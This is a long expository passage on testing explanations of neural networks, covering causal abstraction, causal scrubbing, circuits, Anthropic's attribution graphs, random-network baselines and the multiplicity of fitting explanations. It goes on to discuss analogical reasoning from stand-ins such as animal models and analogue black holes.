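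Neuroscientists have long paid special attention to cells that respond strongly to one kind of thing, such as faces. Lindsay describes several studies of artificial networks which found that this selectivity matters much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that networks with more of it can perform worse. Another study examined a common way to compare two systems, checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The results depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to how they did the task. Comparing how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent answers.

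Jonas and Kording chose a system that engineers already understood, but Lindsay prefers networks that nobody understands yet. She worries that people who know the right answer will steer towards it, or will design methods that find only the kinds of mechanism they expect. This worry is reasonable, but a known answer lets researchers check what a method missed. Jonas and Kording had the wiring diagram, so they could see that Granger causality had missed a connection. A successful prediction about an unfamiliar network shows that a method found something real, but not how much it overlooked.

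Lindsay is more optimistic than Lillicrap and Kording. She thinks it reasonable to expect a description of a network that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. If researchers look hard and don't find one, she adds, neuroscientists should take that seriously too.

The neuroscientist's final grade depends on an intervention, so it can go wrong in the same ways as an ablation. If she removes the noise patterns and the network gets no better at reading digits, her method may have found the wrong patterns. Or the later layers may have learned to cancel the noise, so that removing it earlier makes little difference. To find out, she would have to record what those layers did in the runs with and without the noise patterns.

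## Replacing a network with a simpler model and testing the match

A researcher who ablates and patches a network's components usually wants a simpler explanation of the network, such as a short program or a diagram of the parts that matter. If the explanation is good, she can use it as a stand-in to answer questions about the network without running it. She can test it like any other stand-in, by using the explanation and the network to answer the same questions and comparing the answers.

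### Scoring an explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a general framework. The researcher first chooses a set of *causal queries*, which are questions about what the network does normally or what it would do after some intervention, and decides how much weight each one gets. She then chooses what kinds of explanation she will accept and how to measure a wrong answer. The score of an explanation *e* is its expected error:

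L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

Here *q* is a query, D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E is the weighted average over all the queries. A perfect explanation scores zero.

Suppose a sealed device is device A, which adds the first two numbers, stores the result and then adds the third. The researcher considers two explanations, A's steps and B's steps, which add the last two numbers before adding the first. She scores each explanation by the fraction of its answers that are wrong. If all her queries are ordinary sums, both explanations score 0. Now suppose half the queries ask what the device displays after someone sets the stored value to zero. A's steps give the third number, and B's give the first. If the numbers are random digits, these differ nine times out of ten, so B's steps score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while A's steps still score 0.

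The framework separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the adding devices |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The researcher has too little data, or her result depends on the sample | She zeroes the store on three inputs, and in each the first and third numbers happen to be equal |
| Misspecification | No explanation she accepts fits well | She accepts only explanations in which the device adds two numbers |
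| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | She tests only ordinary sums |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | She measures one thing and claims another | She finds that the first two numbers are still in the device's memory, and claims that the device adds them first |

More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but doesn't resolve non-identifiability. If many explanations fit because the researcher allows very flexible ones, *Dead Salmons* recommends allowing fewer explanations. If several pathways in the network could each produce the behaviour alone, it recommends querying more interventions. Dropping queries can't solve the problem, because any explanation that fit all of them perfectly still fits the rest.

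### Agreement with the outputs

The easiest queries are about a network's ordinary outputs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear stand-in to the network's predictions. The stand-in multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the scores below, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

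| Predictor | Match to the network | Match to actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear stand-in, fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear predictor, fitted to the costs | – | 0.78 |

The stand-in matches the network closely but lacks whatever makes the network better than a simple predictor. No linear stand-in could have kept that advantage, because the predictor in the bottom row is already the best linear fit to the costs it was trained on. The 0.67 looks too low, though. If Eshbaugh fitted and scored both linear predictors on the same people, the figures imply that a simple linear correction would have raised the network's score to 0.98. Training should have found such a simple correction, so the two predictors may have been fitted or scored on different people.

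Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only areas in the middle 80 per cent by income. A linear stand-in matched the network about equally well in that middle range and in the richest tenth, scoring about 0.65 in both. In the middle range, the stand-in's typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, against the network's 0.52. In the richest tenth it was 0.84 against 0.93, so the stand-in predicted prices better there than the network it imitated. The score of 0.65 is therefore of very little use to someone who wants to predict house prices. A stand-in meant to show what the network does should copy the network's mistakes too.

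These scores measure only behavioural faithfulness. For mechanistic faithfulness, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires the intermediate values that an explanation gives for each layer to closely match the network's activations there. Eshbaugh's linear stand-in has no intermediate values, so it can't be tested this way. Other researchers change something inside the network and check whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect, as we did to tell the adding devices apart.

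### Swapping a stored value between runs

*Causal abstraction* is a systematic way of making such predictions. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm with named intermediate values, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", and maps the network's activations to those values. She then uses activation patching to copy the activations that supposedly hold one of these values from a run on one input into a run on another. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether its output agrees with the network's.

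With the input 1, 1, 1, both adding devices store 2. If the researcher inserts this 2 while they are working on 2, 3, 5, they give different answers:

A: 2 + 5 = 7

B: 2 + 2 = 4

Devices A and B give different outputs after the swap, even though the inserted value was the same. If her proposed algorithm has A's steps, she predicts 7, which is wrong for device B.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the algorithm and the network agree, which they call *interchange-intervention accuracy*. Device A would score 100 per cent for A's steps. If all the numbers are random digits, device B would score 6.7 per cent, because the two devices occasionally display the same thing by chance after a swap. In the framework's terms, the queries are the swaps, the accepted explanations are the possible mappings, and the expected error is one minus the accuracy.

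*Causal scrubbing*, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by making swaps that should not matter if the explanation is right. If the device stores only the sum of the first two numbers, then 2, 3, 5 and 4, 1, 9 should produce the same stored value, so the researcher can insert the value from a run on 4, 1, 9 into a run on 2, 3, 5. Device A stores 5 on both runs and still displays 10. Device B stored 1 + 9 = 10 on the other run, so it now displays 2 + 10 = 12. In a network, the researcher would make every swap that her explanation permits, often in many places at once, and measure how much worse the network gets at the task.

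A vague explanation can pass this test too easily. If someone claims that the store depends in some way on all three numbers, the only swap this claim allows is with a run on the same numbers, which never changes anything. The claim is true of both devices but hardly explains either. A scrubbing result is therefore impressive only if the explanation allowed many swaps that could have changed the output.

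### Circuits

Many explanations of networks are *circuits*, subsets of a network's parts and connections that produce some behaviour by themselves. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the outputs stay the same. But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out something important.

*Dead Salmons* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input is 0 or 1, a left unit and a right unit each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher sets the right unit to zero, the left unit still produces the correct output every time. The right unit also works alone, as do both units together, so only the empty circuit of the four possible ones ever fails.

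She might prefer the smallest circuit that works, but the left and right units are interchangeable, so she has no reason to choose one over the other. This rule also excludes the circuit with both units, which is the only complete description of the network.

More interventions solve the problem. When the input is 0 and she sets the left unit to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only the right unit outputs 0 because it has no left unit to set, so this test rules it out. Setting the right unit to 1 rules out the left-only circuit in the same way. The circuit with both units matches the network in both tests.

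Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, used two further tests that catch this kind of mistake. A circuit is *complete* if removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network always has about the same effect. The left-only circuit fails this test because it always outputs 0 without the left unit, while the whole network still works without it. A circuit is *minimal* if removing any part has an effect, at least once some of the others are gone. Removing the left unit has no effect while the right unit is working, but has a large effect once the right unit is gone. So the circuit with both units is complete and, by this definition, minimal.

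Nobody can run these tests in full on a large circuit. A circuit with 20 parts has more than a million combinations of parts to remove, so researchers test only a sample and may miss the combination that would have revealed a backup part.

### Anthropic's replacement models

A circuit is made of the network's own parts, which are often hard to interpret. A single unit in a language network may respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network has to represent more concepts than it has units. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced many of these units with ones that are easier to understand. They studied a small 18-layer network and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial networks.

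The new units are called *features*. Each one reads the network's running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The team trained the features to reproduce the outputs of the original feedforward units and penalized having many features active at once. The sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features, with only about a hundred active at each position in a text. A researcher can look at the texts that activate a feature and often see what they have in common.

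To build the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward units with the features and left the attention heads in place. They then compared its most likely next word (or piece of a word) with the original's. The best replacement for the 18-layer network agreed with it on 50 per cent of the test prompts. To leave out easy words, the team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure doesn't measure how often the two would agree on ordinary text. One reason they disagree is that small errors in early layers change the inputs of later layers, which then produce further errors.

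Half is not a very good match for a stand-in, so the team built a separate *local* replacement for each prompt they studied. They ran the original network on the prompt and recorded, at every layer and position, the difference between what the feedforward units produced and what the features produced. They then added these differences to the replacement as *error terms*. They also fixed the attention patterns and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. Attention patterns determine how much each position takes from earlier ones. With these changes, the local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

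This perfect match is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the mechanism is right. Comparing all the intermediate activations wouldn't help, because on this prompt they also match by construction. Suppose a layer of the original produces 10 and the features produce 8, so the error term is 2. If a researcher suppresses an earlier feature and the output of this layer's features falls to 5, the local replacement still adds 2 and gives 7. The original might also give 7, but it might give 6 if part of the error depended on the suppressed feature. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is exact at one point and gets worse further away.

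With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms. If a feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a later one has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. The team draws these contributions as arrows in an *attribution graph*. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the ones with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people then group similar features by hand.

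In one example, the 18-layer network had to complete a made-up acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and correctly produced "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each path, features for the word activate features that favour its first letter in the right position, which then activate features that favour "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is partway through an acronym that starts with N.

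The word "National" hardly appears in this explanation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the attention heads attend to, which the graph takes as given. An attribution graph can therefore show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved. It also can't explain whatever passes through the error terms, because they have arrows going out but none coming in.

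To check the graphs, the team pushed the original network's activations in the direction of a particular feature and measured whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The effects were "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This is the most important evidence for the method, since the simpler model's outputs either match the network's only 50 per cent of the time or are guaranteed to match. But agreement about which features rise and fall is a weaker result than agreement about how much, because a graph can get the first right and still be wrong about which of two paths matters more.

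Two months later, Anthropic released software for making such graphs of other networks. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a network's steps, which seems fair. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have worked together to replicate and extend the results.

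Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, suggest reorganising a network's own calculation into simpler parts without changing what it computes, instead of training an approximate replacement. If this works exactly, no error terms are needed. They also want a stricter test of explanations, in which someone who has only the explanation of a part must be able to reconstruct what that part does, to within a chosen tolerance. Calling a part "a mathematical function" is true but fails this test. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the most concise.

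### Explanations of random networks

A method that finds a mechanism in a trained network might also find one where none exists. *Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will appear to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

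A network with random weights is the equivalent of a dead salmon, because it has learned nothing. Several common methods still find apparently meaningful patterns in such networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a network, can look plausible even after someone randomises its weights. One team extracted apparently meaningful features from random language networks using sparse autoencoders, a method closely related to the one behind Anthropic's features. So a feature that looks meaningful to a person isn't necessarily something the network learned to use.

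The obvious check is to run the same method on many random networks and see whether the trained network does better. If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a good score by chance (the p-value) is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01.

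*Dead Salmons* applied this check to *probes*, small predictors trained to read some property from a network's activations. In the first test, probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using activations from BERT, a language network. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than random guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the same network, though those on later layers came closer.

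BERT may still encode information about film reviews despite this result. A random network scrambles the words it receives but keeps some of the information in them, so a probe can learn to pick out the scrambled version of "terrible". The comparison measures how much the trained layers add to what was already in the words. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

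In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. *Dead Salmons* kept the trained lists of numbers that represent words in a small network, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the layers after them. Probes on these lists alone scored about 0.45, on the same scale as Eshbaugh's figures. Passing the lists through the random layers reduced the score to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes on the trained network's last layers scored clearly higher than that, so its layers had learned something about geography, but probes could already read much of the geographic information from the lists themselves.

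Researchers can randomise one block of layers instead of the whole network to find out whether that block matters, or use a half-trained version to see when an effect appears. These checks take little work, but a trained network can easily pass them and still have thousands of competing explanations.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations for tiny networks they had trained to compute simple logical functions, such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

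They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swapping activations would give perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways.

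When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, presumably because it had fewer spare units, but they stopped falling after about four functions.

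Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another of the team's XOR networks, 4 of 56 possible formulas fitted, in 12 ways. Two of the four are logically equivalent: "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both inputs are 1 or that neither is". The matching explanations use the same two units and differ only in whether one value of a unit stands for "both" or for "not both", which most people would call a difference in wording. But each formula also fitted with a different choice of units, because two units in the first layer had the same function. This is a real difference, and anyone planning to ablate one of those two units would need to know about it.

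These networks are far smaller than any that people use. Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in just its last few layers. This is some evidence that the problem doesn't disappear with size, though telling zeros from ones is a very simple task. A large language network has to do much more with each unit, which might leave fewer alternative circuits, but it also has vastly more units, and nobody can count its circuits to find out which effect is larger.

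### Mappings that do the work

Another weakness of causal abstraction is that the researcher also chooses the mapping. Suppose a version of device B keeps all three numbers in memory until the last moment, then adds the last two and finally the first. While it works on 2, 3, 5, a researcher looks for A's intermediate value, the sum of the first two numbers. Her mapping can add the 2 and the 3 in memory. To swap in the value 2 from the run on 1, 1, 1, she changes the first number so that the first two add up to 2, and leaves the other numbers alone. The memory now holds −1, 3 and 5, and device B displays 7, as A would after the same swap. The swap works for every pair of inputs, even though only her mapping, and never the device, adds the first two numbers.

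Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that does the task, with perfect interchange accuracy. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can, and that the network has enough units to match the steps of the algorithm. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can lead to any of the possible outputs. A complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and compute new activations that produce the required output.

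The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, and finding it might be impractical, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In their first task, a small network was trained to look at two pairs of items and decide whether both pairs match or neither does. With linear mappings, the proposed algorithms fitted the network's early layers well and the third layer much worse, a pattern earlier researchers had taken as a clue about where the network does each step. With flexible mappings, this pattern disappeared, and two of the three algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. A flexible mapping also scored more than 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

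They then tested language networks from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, on sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they proposed has one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest networks learned the task. Flexible mappings nonetheless reached 100 per cent on random networks of every size, which couldn't do the task.

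Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps. For the largest network, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the network learned the task. But the linear mappings sometimes did better than the network, so they may have been computing part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that linear mappings are the right ones, and there is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Requiring linearity also wouldn't have helped with my altered device B, because adding two numbers is already linear.

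Another remedy is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. It had learned how to steer the network for particular names, but didn't capture anything the network uses for names in general. This test seems more promising than restricting the mapping in advance, because it doesn't require knowing how the network stores information.

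### One true mechanism or a useful explanation

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that several explanations fit the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the calculations a network learned to perform contain an explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it. They argue that there is only one such explanation. On their view, finding 45,000 interpretations of one network shows that the tests are too weak, because at most one of those interpretations describes what the network does.

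*Dead Salmons* takes the more pragmatic view that there is no single correct explanation and that researchers should choose one based on what they can do with it. But once they have chosen the queries, the explanations they will accept and the measure of error, which explanation scores best is a matter of fact. If several are equally good, they should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues point out that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

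Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can produce the output a researcher expected by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Both could be right, since someone who wants to steer a network may not care which pathway produces the output.

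In practice the two sides often need the same experiments. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the two-unit network from ever producing a 1. The left-only circuit predicts all the network's normal outputs, so she deletes the left unit, but the outputs don't change. The circuit was useless to her because it omitted the right-hand unit, even though she had no interest in finding the one true mechanism. She needed to test what would happen after an ablation, and the same test would have shown a realist that the circuit was wrong.

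## Carrying a finding over as a hypothesis about the original

The engineer who wanted a two-unit network to stop producing a 1 could delete a unit and see what happened. Researchers often can't experiment directly on the system they want to learn about. It would be wrong to feed people a suspected poison to find out whether it causes cancer, and nobody can get near a black hole. In such cases, a researcher has to rely much more on her stand-in, so she needs a good reason to think her findings also hold for the original.

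### Hesse's billiard balls

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of a stand-in into three groups. She used the example of a physicist who thinks of a gas as a box of tiny billiard balls. Both balls and molecules move and collide, and these known similarities form the *positive analogy*. Billiard balls are shiny and coloured but molecules aren't, so these features belong to the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* contains the features of billiard balls that molecules might or might not share, as far as the physicist knows.

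New hypotheses come from the neutral analogy, because the physicist already knows whether gases share the model's other properties. Billiard balls take up space, for example, so nobody can squeeze a box of them below a certain size. If molecules take up space too, a gas at very high pressure should be harder to compress than a gas of points, and real gases are. Billiard balls also lose a little energy whenever they collide, and soon come to rest. If molecules did the same, the gas in a sealed, insulated flask would gradually cool, which doesn't happen. Both hypotheses were reasonable, and the physicist had to study gases to find out which was true.

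A stand-in has too many neutral features to test them all. Hesse thought the promising ones were causally connected to features that the two systems are known to share. A box of balls resists squeezing because the balls have a size and keep moving, whatever their colour. Abrantes's *Analogical reasoning and modeling in the sciences* describes a computer program by the psychologist Dedre Gentner that uses a similar idea. The program matches the relations between things, not their appearance, and gives priority to carrying over whole systems of connected relations. In the solar system, the planets revolve around the sun because it attracts them and is much heavier. Given that an atom's nucleus attracts its electrons and is much heavier than they are, the program would generate the hypothesis that the electrons revolve around it for the same reason.

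Critics object that Gentner's program relies heavily on a programmer, who writes the descriptions of both systems. The program matches two relations only if they have the same name, so most of the work may go into choosing the descriptions. Abrantes mentions that, according to two other researchers, the solar system played no important part in the discovery of the atom's structure, and that the same is apparently true of billiard balls and gases. An analogy can still suggest questions about a theory that someone reached in another way.

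Hesse also distinguished *material* analogies, in which the two systems share some properties, from purely *formal* ones, in which they share only the same mathematics. A pendulum and an electric circuit are formally analogous. Hesse thought only a material analogy could give a reason to believe a new claim about the target.

### Testing on animals and getting ideas from them

Mice and people share many properties, so medical research should be a good case for material analogy. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, the philosophers LaFollette and Shanks (1995) distinguish two ways of using an animal. Researchers who use it as a *causal analogue* expect the result to hold in people because the same mechanism is at work in both. Those who use it as a *hypothetical analogue* only get an idea from it, which they then test on people. LaFollette and Shanks think animals are a good source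 of ideas but a poor way of testing them.

One of their examples is phenol, a poison that the body makes easier to excrete by attaching it to sulphate or glucuronic acid. Pigs attach 95 per cent of it to glucuronic acid. A researcher who had studied pigs might reasonably guess that people do the same, but people use glucuronic acid for only 12 per cent and sulphate for 80 per cent. Rats use sulphate for 45 per cent and glucuronic acid for 40 per cent, so a researcher who had studied rats would have made a better guess, but she couldn't have known that without data from people.

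All these animals get rid of phenol, just as devices A and B both add three numbers. LaFollette and Shanks call it a fallacy to infer from a shared function that two species have the same mechanism. Birds and mammals both oxygenate their blood, for instance, but air flows one way through a bird's lungs and in and out of a mammal's.

LaFollette and Shanks also think that close relatedness is a poor guide to whether a finding will carry over. Rats and mice give the same result for only 70 per cent of the chemicals tested for causing cancer, and for 51 per cent if the cancer must also occur in the same place. Of fifteen substances thought to cause human birth defects, only eight caused defects in any of the other primate species tested. The phenol example doesn't support this point, though, because LaFollette and Shanks believed that people are more closely related to pigs than to rats, and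 later genetic studies found the opposite.

A mechanism that two species share can still have different effects in each if it depends on something they don't share. A human gene, for example, can do something different in a mouse. LaFollette and Shanks therefore count an animal as a causal analogue of people only if the two have no relevant causal differences. They doubt that many animals meet this condition. Mice and rats resisted thalidomide, the drug that caused severe limb defects in human babies, while rabbits' responses varied and most of the primates tested were affected.

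The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, a defender of animal research, held that poisons and medicines affect people and animals in the same way, "save for differences in degree". Toxicologists who take this view adjust the dose for body weight and surface area. LaFollette and Shanks answer that adjusting for size cannot make up for a missing chemical pathway, and that primates have at least seven pathways found in no other animals.

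The American Medical Association instead defended animal research by its record, claiming that virtually every medical advance of the twentieth century had depended on animals, directly or indirectly. LaFollette and Shanks reply that in the standard examples, such as insulin and polio, researchers got ideas from work on animals and then developed them. They add that scientists and historians report successes more often than failures, so nobody can judge animal research by counting published successes.

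Ronald Giere, who defended similarity as the basis of modelling, pointed out that all of the thirty or so substances then known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. But a test that gave a positive result for every chemical would have the same perfect record. LaFollette and Shanks cite 20 chemicals that probably don't cause cancer in people, 19 of which caused it in rats. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new chemicals cause cancer in people, and that the rat test gives a positive result for all of them and for 95 per cent of the harmless ones. It will then give 955 positive results, and a positive result will raise the probability that a chemical causes cancer in people from 10 per cent to only 10.5 per cent.

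The test is probably better than this. LaFollette and Shanks also cite an estimate that rodent tests would misclassify 30 per cent of chemicals, with 27 per cent false alarms and 3 per cent missed dangers. If 95 per cent of harmless chemicals really caused false alarms, these figures would imply that about 72 per cent of all the chemicals tested cause cancer in people, which is hard to believe. If the true proportion is 10 per cent, the estimate implies that a positive result raises the probability of danger to about 21 per cent. That is weak evidence, but it is evidence. (The estimate assumes that rats match people as well as they match mice, which LaFollette and Shanks consider highly questionable.)

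Their distinction between testing an idea and suggesting one is also less sharp than it looks. They say a scientist might have a good idea about phenol after jogging or listening to Beethoven, but this wouldn't make jogging a scientific model, because there is no reason to expect it to help anyone else. Studying animals does help other scientists, presumably because ideas from animals are true more often than ideas from jogging. If so, the fact that an idea came from an animal is some reason to believe it, though how much depends on the animal and the question.

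### The extrapolator's circle

To judge how well a finding in mice applies to people, a researcher seems to need the knowledge she was hoping to get from the mice. She can't tell whether a chemical affects both in the same way unless she already knows how it affects people, and in that case she no longer needs the mice. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries*.

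A researcher could assume that a finding carries over unless she knows of a reason it shouldn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this rule oddly makes her most entitled to generalise when she knows least about the two species, because she then knows of the fewest differences between them.

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. The researcher first works out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the stand-in. She then compares the stand-in with the target only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. She can sometimes skip some of these steps too. If the chain runs from A through B and C to D, and any important difference at B or C would also show up at D, she only needs to compare D. She would still have to consider differences that arise after D.

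Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on crops such as peanuts and maize. Scientists knew that it caused cancer in rats but had found no such effect in mice. People exposed to more of it had more cancer, but this correlation could have had another cause, and an experiment on people would have been unethical. Scientists therefore needed to know whether people responded to aflatoxin more like rats or mice.

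The body processes aflatoxin in two phases, and toxicologists know that species often differ in how they process poisons. The first phase was similar in mice, rats and people, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice made the products harmless much more effectively than rats or people did. In rats, one of these products attached to the DNA of liver cells, and cells damaged in this way had unusually many mutations of a particular type. Scientists found the same type of mutation when they exposed human cells to aflatoxin in a dish. Steel concluded that the rat was the better model. The method avoids the circle because he could reach this conclusion without anyone having traced the whole process in a living person.

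The human cells also had more of this DNA damage than the rats did, so the effect on people might be at least as large as the effect on rats. Trott notes that the comparison is between human cells in a dish and cells in living rats, so someone should also check rat cells in a dish.

Comparative process tracing works well here partly because toxicologists had studied many other poisons and knew where to look. In a newer field, a researcher may not know which steps tend to differ. People who deliberately train a network to show a fault, to learn how other networks might develop it, have very little such experience. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that even in medicine, knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which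 were associated with sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who didn't.

Trott is less sure that the method works in the social sciences, where an intervention can change the mechanism itself. Steel discusses a village in Malaysia where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Nearly everyone was better off at first, but farmers had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring labourers. Labourers' wages fell, and landowners had less reason to give the feasts and bonuses they had once used to secure workers. Researchers who carefully compared the village with another before the project would have been studying an economy that the project then replaced.

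### How much a shared mechanism is worth

A little arithmetic shows why the comparison of mechanisms matters so much. Suppose a researcher is certain that a chemical has some effect in mice. Let *s* be the probability that people have the same mechanism. If they do, the chemical has the effect in people with a probability of 0.95. If they don't, it might still have the effect for some other reason, with a probability of 0.2. Her credence that it has the effect in people should be

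0.95*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.75*s*

If *s* is 0.3, this comes to 0.425, and if *s* is 0.9, it comes to 0.875. She could repeat the experiment on ten thousand more mice, but as long as *s* stays at 0.3, her credence will stay at 0.425. (If she had begun with doubts about the effect in mice, the extra mice could have removed them, but they couldn't have taken her any higher than this.)

Suppose she compares one step of the process in mouse and human cells. She gives a match a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.3 if it isn't. If the step matches, *s* rises from 0.3 to 0.56, and her credence about people rises from 0.425 to 0.62. A second, independent match would raise that credence to 0.80. If the first comparison showed no match, her credence would instead fall to 0.24. She could therefore learn more about people from one comparison with human cells than from all the extra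 mice.

This assumes that experiments on the stand-in are no evidence about *s*, which is reasonable if she only uses one strain of mice, but less so if she finds the same effect in mice, dogs, chickens and frogs. The effect evidently doesn't depend on most of the many differences between these animals, so it may not depend on what is special about people either. Some physicists make the same argument about black holes.

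### Black holes and sound

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should give off faint heat radiation. In units that leave out some constants, its temperature is

T = ħκ / 2π

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant from quantum physics and κ is the strength of gravity at the *horizon*, the boundary from which light can't escape. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, the temperature is about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. Space is already full of background radiation more than forty million times as hot, so nobody can expect to detect it.

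The calculation also has a problem. The black hole's gravity enormously stretches the waves of any light that escapes from near the horizon. Tracing Hawking's radiation back to where it started therefore gives wavelengths so short that physicists expect the equations he used to fail. Nobody knows which equations should replace them.

In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying sound instead. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, imagine a loudspeaker under the plughole of a bath. If the water drains faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound gets out. The place where the water reaches the speed of sound acts as a horizon, and physicists call the system a *dumb hole* because it is silent. Unruh showed that sound waves in such a flow obey equations of the same form as those Hawking used. A dumb hole should therefore give off a faint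 hiss, and the same formula gives its temperature if κ is the rate at which the flow speeds up at the horizon.

The sound equations fail at very short wavelengths too, because they treat the fluid as continuous when it is made of atoms. But physicists understand atoms, and they can test by experiment whether the hiss survives. In 2011 Silke Weinfurtner, Unruh and others reported a version of the effect in water waves, though they had to trigger it by sending waves in. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported that it had happened spontaneously in a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas whose atoms behave as a single quantum system. He measured the connection between pairs of sound particles on opposite sides of the horizon, which nobody could do with a black hole. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) also lists a later condensate experiment.

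Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that experiments like these could confirm that real black holes radiate. They agreed that having the same equations isn't enough. But they reasoned that if the effect appears in water, condensates and other materials that are very different at the smallest scale, it apparently doesn't depend on what happens at that scale, so the unknown small-scale physics of black holes shouldn't matter either. A 2005 calculation by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold supports this, under certain conditions. Thébault had already concluded in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) that a condensate could "stand in" for a black hole and provide the same type of evidence as an ordinary experiment.

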